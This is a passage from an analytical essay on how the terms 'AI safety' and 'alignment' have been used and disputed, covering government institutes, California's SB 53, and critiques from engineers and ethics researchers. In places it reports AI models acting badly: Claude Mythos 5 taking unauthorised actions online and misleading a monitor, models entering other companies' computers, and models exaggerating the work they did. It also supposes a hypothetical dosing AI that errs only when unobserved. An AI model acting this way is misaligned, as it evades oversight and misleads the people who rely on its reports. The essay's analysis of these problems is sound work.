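Krueger's main complaint in 2026 was that people call an AI "aligned" without saying how they know. Finding out whether an AI is trustworthy, which he calls assurance, is a separate problem from making it trustworthy and may be much harder. Developers don't write an AI's goals directly. They train it by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, and then have to guess what it has learned. Krueger argues that a company that calls its model aligned means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

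Anthropic's experience supports his view. Its July judgement relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs, and the company later said it should have been more careful. Its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. When it tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. To its credit, the company published the correction itself and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

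Krueger also dislikes talk of "solving" alignment. No AI has ever been perfectly aligned, so he thinks people should ask how aligned is aligned enough, and nobody knows. He adds that an AI that follows instructions well may not have values you would trust if it acted on its own, and that methods that work now may fail on a superintelligence designed by other AIs.

He says all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That is true of the ones he lists, but a loose definition can also make it look worse. For example, a reader who hears that current AIs are "pretty misaligned" may imagine something more sinister than a program that exaggerates how much work it has done.

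### From "safety" to "security"

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "alignment" as the term more closely tied to existential risk. Within five years, at least some people had largely reversed this usage and associated "safety" more closely with that risk. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Governments contributed to this change.

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The United States announced an institute of the same name that month.

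Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained about censorship and regulation when he announced the change.

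Krueger blames the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry, which he says treated "AI safety" as a left-wing cause and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because much of the early safety work on language models had dealt with racial and gender bias. This is one participant's interpretation, but it fits what the two ministers said.

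The British decision is also a much clearer example of the usual story than anything that happened to the word "alignment". Politicians renamed an organisation concerned with severe risks, choosing the word "security", and the minister responsible said openly that it would leave bias to others.

After the change, the institute still worked on risks other than hacking and spying. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a test by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, though nobody was attacking or stealing the model.

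Other official bodies kept the word "safety" and its wide meaning. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment in its first full edition in January 2025. The 2026 edition concentrates on newer risks from the most capable systems, but it still discusses fraud, unreliable software and lost jobs alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

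### Laws that count the dead

Legislators can avoid much of this trouble by describing the harm. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

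A court can apply this without deciding what alignment is. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and lists what counts as one. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which most alignment researchers would recognise as their subject. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

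Definitions like this also make disagreements easier to settle, because people know what is in dispute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, for example, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50.

The drawback is that the law puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same category as one that kills everybody. Bostrom separated the two because nobody can learn from the second and try again. Combining them may not matter much in practice, since a company that guards against the smaller disaster will often make the larger one less likely too.

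The words "single incident" in California's definition matter more, because under them a gradual loss of control wouldn't count as a catastrophe unless a particular event along the way killed enough people or destroyed enough property. Krueger and others have argued that people could lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems that serve those institutions faithfully but serve ordinary people badly. The European Union's AI Act might cover some of this, because its term "systemic risk" includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, with no minimum number of victims.

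## 2023–2026: Ethics researchers and safety engineers dispute the separation

Some ethics researchers and safety engineers concluded that research on catastrophic risk should not have been a separate field. Companies and governments had mostly not asked whether it should be separate when they broadened the meanings of "safety" and "alignment".

Researchers objected to the separation years before 2023. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as split into "presentists" and "futurists" and thought both had more important things to argue about. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly disconnected communities, one studying immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms and the other studying machines that might acquire broad superhuman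 abilities. They called this apparent disconnection a mistake, since the issues had many connections and each group had good reasons to take the other's concerns seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh worked at CSER, the Cambridge centre that had called Bostrom and Yudkowsky "AI safety researchers" in 2015, so the criticism came partly from inside the group that had set itself apart.

Later critics were less polite. The engineers among them thought that alignment researchers had misunderstood what safety is.

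### Safety as a property of the whole system

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, objected to how AI researchers used her profession's vocabulary. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explained that engineers use "requirement" to mean a statement of what a system must do for the people who want it. They use "safety" to mean keeping the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it does exactly what those people wanted. By these definitions, value alignment is a requirement, and Khlaaf denied that it belongs to safety at all. She thought the confusion had let companies neglect safety, because they could call a system safe if it did what they intended.

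Suppose a company wants its self-driving vans to deliver parcels by noon. A van that shares this aim meets the requirement, but somebody still has to ask who else is on the road and what could go wrong. Christiano could answer that the company also doesn't want pedestrians killed, so a van that was really trying to do what the company wanted would slow down near a school. But that answer covers only the harms the company cares about, so it doesn't help neighbours woken by the vans at five in the morning if the company doesn't mind waking them.

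Alignment is therefore not sufficient for safety, and by Khlaaf's definition it isn't necessary either. A factory robot that has learned to throw parts instead of placing them is badly misaligned, but it harms nobody if it works in a cage that cuts the power whenever someone opens the door.

Engineers define a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and they judge its risk by how likely and how severe the harm is. Both depend on the setting. Imagine that a hospital uses an AI to suggest drug doses, that 1 suggestion in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that a nurse catches 95% of these errors. One patient in 20,000 then gets a dangerous dose. If the hospital stops the nurse's checks, the figure rises to one in 1,000, even though the model is the same.

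In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) looked for this kind of failure in real accidents. They seem to have written the paper around 2020, well before it appeared online, while they were at New York University's AI Now Institute. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot and found a real case of each.

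Their example of unsafe exploration was Uber, which sent self-driving cars onto public roads to collect data. Each car had an operator who was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the cars killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone.

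Uber already had a way to deal with inattentive operators. Managers could review how operators had behaved on their drives and correct those who weren't watching the road, but they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe wrote that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. This slightly overstates the finding. The board named the distracted operator as the probable cause and traced several contributing failures, including poor supervision of operators, to that culture. Better software might have saved the woman, but so might closer supervision with the tools Uber already had.

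The same was true of an earlier crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. MIRI's theorists had asked whether a machine would let people switch it off, but this driver could have braked at any time. He had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

In another of their cases, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved a remarkably effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use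 it on a patient. Raji and Dobbe suggested that machine learning is unsuitable for some uses, a problem that is hard to discover by studying the model alone.

Khlaaf proposed specifying the conditions in which a system is supposed to work and assessing its risks separately for each use. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against specific standards. By the same reasoning, nobody can say whether a general-purpose chatbot is "safe" until they know what people will do with it. This is sound advice for a hospital that buys an AI system, but it is harder for the company that sells one to follow, because customers like general-purpose models for the uses that the company didn't foresee.

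Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, later directed a system-safety critique at the first International AI Safety Report.

The engineers' case is convincing about cars and hospitals, but the dose calculation makes an assumption that alignment researchers would dispute. It multiplies the model's error rate by the nurse's, which assumes that the model is equally likely to make a mistake whether the nurse is careful or tired. A system with a hidden reason to give wrong doses could give them only on shifts when nobody was checking. Tests might still show that the model makes one error in 1,000 and that the nurse catches 95% of errors, yet every wrong dose would reach a patient. Khlaaf accepted that her profession's methods have limits here. Engineers decide how a learning system learns, but not what it learns, so many of their techniques for building confidence in ordinary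 software don't apply.

Anthropic's accidents in 2026 show why the two groups need each other. The models could attack real companies only because Anthropic had configured its tests incorrectly, but more careful models would have done little harm despite that error.

### "Product development in disguise"

Ethics researchers complained mainly about priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, money and public attention are limited, so devoting them to improbable disasters takes them away from harms that AI is already doing and delays justice for the people harmed, who are often badly off to begin with. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint about ethics researchers, that their calls for justice and inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to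 act on.

The distraction argument is about what people fund and discuss, so a name matters to it only if it changes those decisions. A foundation that funds "AI safety" only to prevent extinction will turn a fairness researcher away, but it might have done the same if the field had another name.

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Jessica Dai argued that AI companies' alignment research often amounts to "product development in disguise". She compared training a chatbot on people's preferences to the focus groups that manufacturers used long before anyone worried about superintelligence. She also argued that people would want any chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that Anthropic was using its alignment work to advertise Claude.

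Dai suspected that this training changes how a model sounds more than what it has learned. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian female student whose name began with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and resentful of their parents' high expectations. She also thought that Christiano's definition made alignment look more manageable than it is, since it leaves aside what to do when people disagree or want something bad. Christiano had left those problems out on purpose, but a company that adopts his definition may be glad to avoid them.

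She worried that the companies' alignment work might do little to prevent a catastrophe because it was so well suited to selling chatbots. David Krueger, who fears extinction, had made a very similar complaint earlier that year when he argued that modest progress in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI. She did not claim that the word "alignment" takes money away from ethics research.

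Dai went further and argued that every story about AI causing extinction depends on people first deciding to hand important decisions over to algorithms. This is too strong, because people can also give an AI access by accident, as when Anthropic's models got into other companies' computers without anyone deciding to let them in. She also thought that excited talk about superhuman machines makes people more likely to hand over such decisions, which is plausible, though she offered no evidence for it.

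None of these critics measured whether funding had moved from one kind of research to the other. The closest available figure comes from Roytburg and Miller, who counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics research had evidently not disappeared, but two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, and paper counts are a poor measure of funding.

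### What the reviews counted

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used counts to try to settle what "AI safety" research is about. They objected that people had come to equate the field with preventing extinction. They thought this put off researchers with other motives and made people sceptical of extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

"AI Safety for Everyone", by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviews 383 papers and sorts them by eight kinds of risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and completed the search on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use.

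The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with what the reviewers called undesirable behaviour. This group included papers on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) added that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

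The review shows that much peer-reviewed research under the name "AI safety" is reliability research. It can't show how people who worry about extinction spend their time. The search terms included "robust", which favors papers about robustness. The reviewers also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of those people publish, and acknowledged this limit. The result was to be expected, since by the end of 2023 "AI safety" had included ordinary machine-learning failures for more than seven years.

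Kasirzadeh also responded to the objection that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligence. She wrote that aviation safety began with simple inspections and became strict through decades of learning from failures. This is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because Bostrom originally argued that some failures leave nobody to learn from them.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. Their definition would include work on biased hiring software, cyberattacks and human extinction. It would exclude work on whether a government may legitimately let algorithms make certain decisions, unless that work aimed to reduce harm.

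They recommended this definition partly because it would lead to less harm. They compared a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. The second will automatically pass over some useful projects. It will also favour researchers who already share its outlook, since two teams could run the same experiment on a present-day model and only one would think to describe it as preparation for superintelligence.

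The comparison is a little too easy, because a community that could rank every project by expected harm prevented would do better than any other almost by definition. Real committees have to guess how much harm a project will prevent. Suppose one applicant can show that her method halves a known bias in hiring software, and another hopes to reduce the chance of extinction by an amount nobody can measure. A cautious committee will probably choose the first every year, even if the second project is worth more. With a separate budget for catastrophic risk, the committee doesn't have to compare the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reply that each project should win on its merits, and they suspected that work on catastrophes would not generally win.

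They also disagreed with the safety engineers about what should replace the present separation. They wanted safety to include alignment, which Khlaaf wanted to keep out, and they rejected any rule that the field must use engineering methods.

In March 2026 the two reviewers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, published a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. It compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. One reviewer read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories. They found that ethics and safety researchers often study the same subjects for different reasons.

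| Shared subject | What ethics papers mostly ask | What safety papers mostly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | Can the people affected understand the decision, and who is accountable when it goes wrong? | What is happening inside the model, and can researchers prevent the failure? |
| Test scores | Do they measure fairness? | Do they measure robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
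| Training data | Where did it come from, and did anyone have the right to use it? | How does it affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |

Some subjects appeared almost entirely on one side. Ethics papers covered algorithms that manage workers, environmental harm and decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety papers covered outsiders who tamper with an AI's reward signal, and AI systems that collude with one another or improve themselves.

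The researchers also measured how similar the two sets of abstracts were in meaning. The sets had grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to the typical ethics paper. The researchers warned that part of the recent change might come from people writing their abstracts with AI, which tends to make everyone's writing sound the same.

### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg, at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beck Miller, at Emory University, studied whether researchers who share a subject also work together by looking at who had written papers with whom.

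They began with 102,329 papers from the twelve conferences. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept the papers that used at least one, and had a language model remove those that didn't belong, which left 6,442. They classed papers that used only safety terms as pure safety, those that used only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those that used both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers, and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

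Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label, safety or ethics. They could connect only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors through five or fewer steps between coauthors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They concluded that the division is structural and that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together.

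The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group alone (73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors), so it must depend on how one counts authors with mixed records. They make up 51% of the 4,564 authors, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of two closed camps.

The method also produces some of the result by itself, because co-authors share their paper's keywords, and the keywords determine their labels. Two colleagues who have published only the same two papers will always have the same label, whatever their attitude to the other field. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between co-authorship and labels, so a comparison with shuffled labels can't correct for this effect.

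The evidence that a few people connect the groups is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, but most scientific communities have a few very well-connected people, and the figure was still 52.9% when the group labels were shuffled.

Co-authorship data can show that people who use one vocabulary seldom publish with people who use the other, and a funder could use this to look for neglected collaborations. The data don't show whether the two groups read each other's work, or whether the gap between them is unusual. Specialists in computer vision may write just as rarely with specialists in speech.

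The main limitation is that the data begin in 2020, when both names were already well established, so they can't show whether the names caused the division. The two groups also had different training and different employers, and might have stayed apart under a single name. A better test would be to compare who applied together before and after a conference or grant programme changed its name but not its rules. No one seems to have done this yet.

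### Size, cause or method

Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought that the size of the harm, though the obvious criterion, was a poor way to separate catastrophic-risk research from other fields, because large and small harms often have the same source. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in its training text. The permanent loss of political freedom would be a larger version of the damage to democracy that other researchers already study.

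The problems that ethics researchers study can also be very large. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts judged the severity of many kinds of AI risk. One comment published with the results calls the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

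The size of a possible failure does affect what evidence people need. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials. A car company can run that many and survive a few failures, but nobody can run even one trial in which failure would kill everyone. Researchers who study such failures have to rely more on theory and indirect evidence. Designers of nuclear reactors face a milder form of the same problem and still belong to safety engineering, so the size of a failure may justify a stricter standard of proof without justifying a separate field.

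The cause of the harm is a better reason for a separate field. Unlike a bridge or a reactor, a system that pursues a goal nobody intended may work against the people and devices meant to contain it, as the dosing system did when it waited for tired nurses. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want a single field, say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous, agentic AI.

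But this boundary covers a different set of problems from the first. It includes the agent that ran past the coin in a video game, which endangered no one, but leaves out the obedient AGI whose owner seizes power. It also includes some ethics research, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers about AI systems with the wrong values built into them. The argument from cause supports a speciality in alignment, in Christiano's sense, more than a field of catastrophic risk.

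Methods are the weakest of the three grounds for separating the fields. Both groups try to learn what people value and build it into machines, and both try to see inside neural networks. Safety researchers almost never bring the people affected by a system into its design, and ethics researchers have not yet taken up monitoring a model's written reasoning. But these habits can change, and ethics researchers already look for bias with autoencoders, which safety researchers use to find concepts inside a model. Still, shared methods don't require the fields to merge, just as hospitals keep heart surgeons and cancer surgeons in different departments even though they use many of the same instruments.

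Krueger's complaint about the label "short-term" suggests a different answer to the critics. If he is right that hardly anyone worked on both AI ethics and car safety, then ethics and reliability had never been a single field, and researchers who worried about extinction didn't break one up.

This also limits what the studies of 2025 and 2026 can show about the usual story. Both the co-authorship study and the larger comparison count robustness as part of safety, along with research on catastrophe. They therefore describe the gap between ethics and safety as a whole, but don't measure the gap within safety between people who worry about extinction and people who work on robustness problems, such as making cars work in fog.

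Krueger's claim has exceptions, including some of the critics. Khlaaf's list of conditions to check before using an AI includes race and disability as well as sensors and software. Raji and Dobbe discussed the crash in Tempe alongside a lawsuit over Netflix customers' private viewing records, and attributed both to leaving too many decisions to the people who build the system. Perhaps unsurprisingly, researchers who already work on both ethics and reliability see less reason for a boundary between them.
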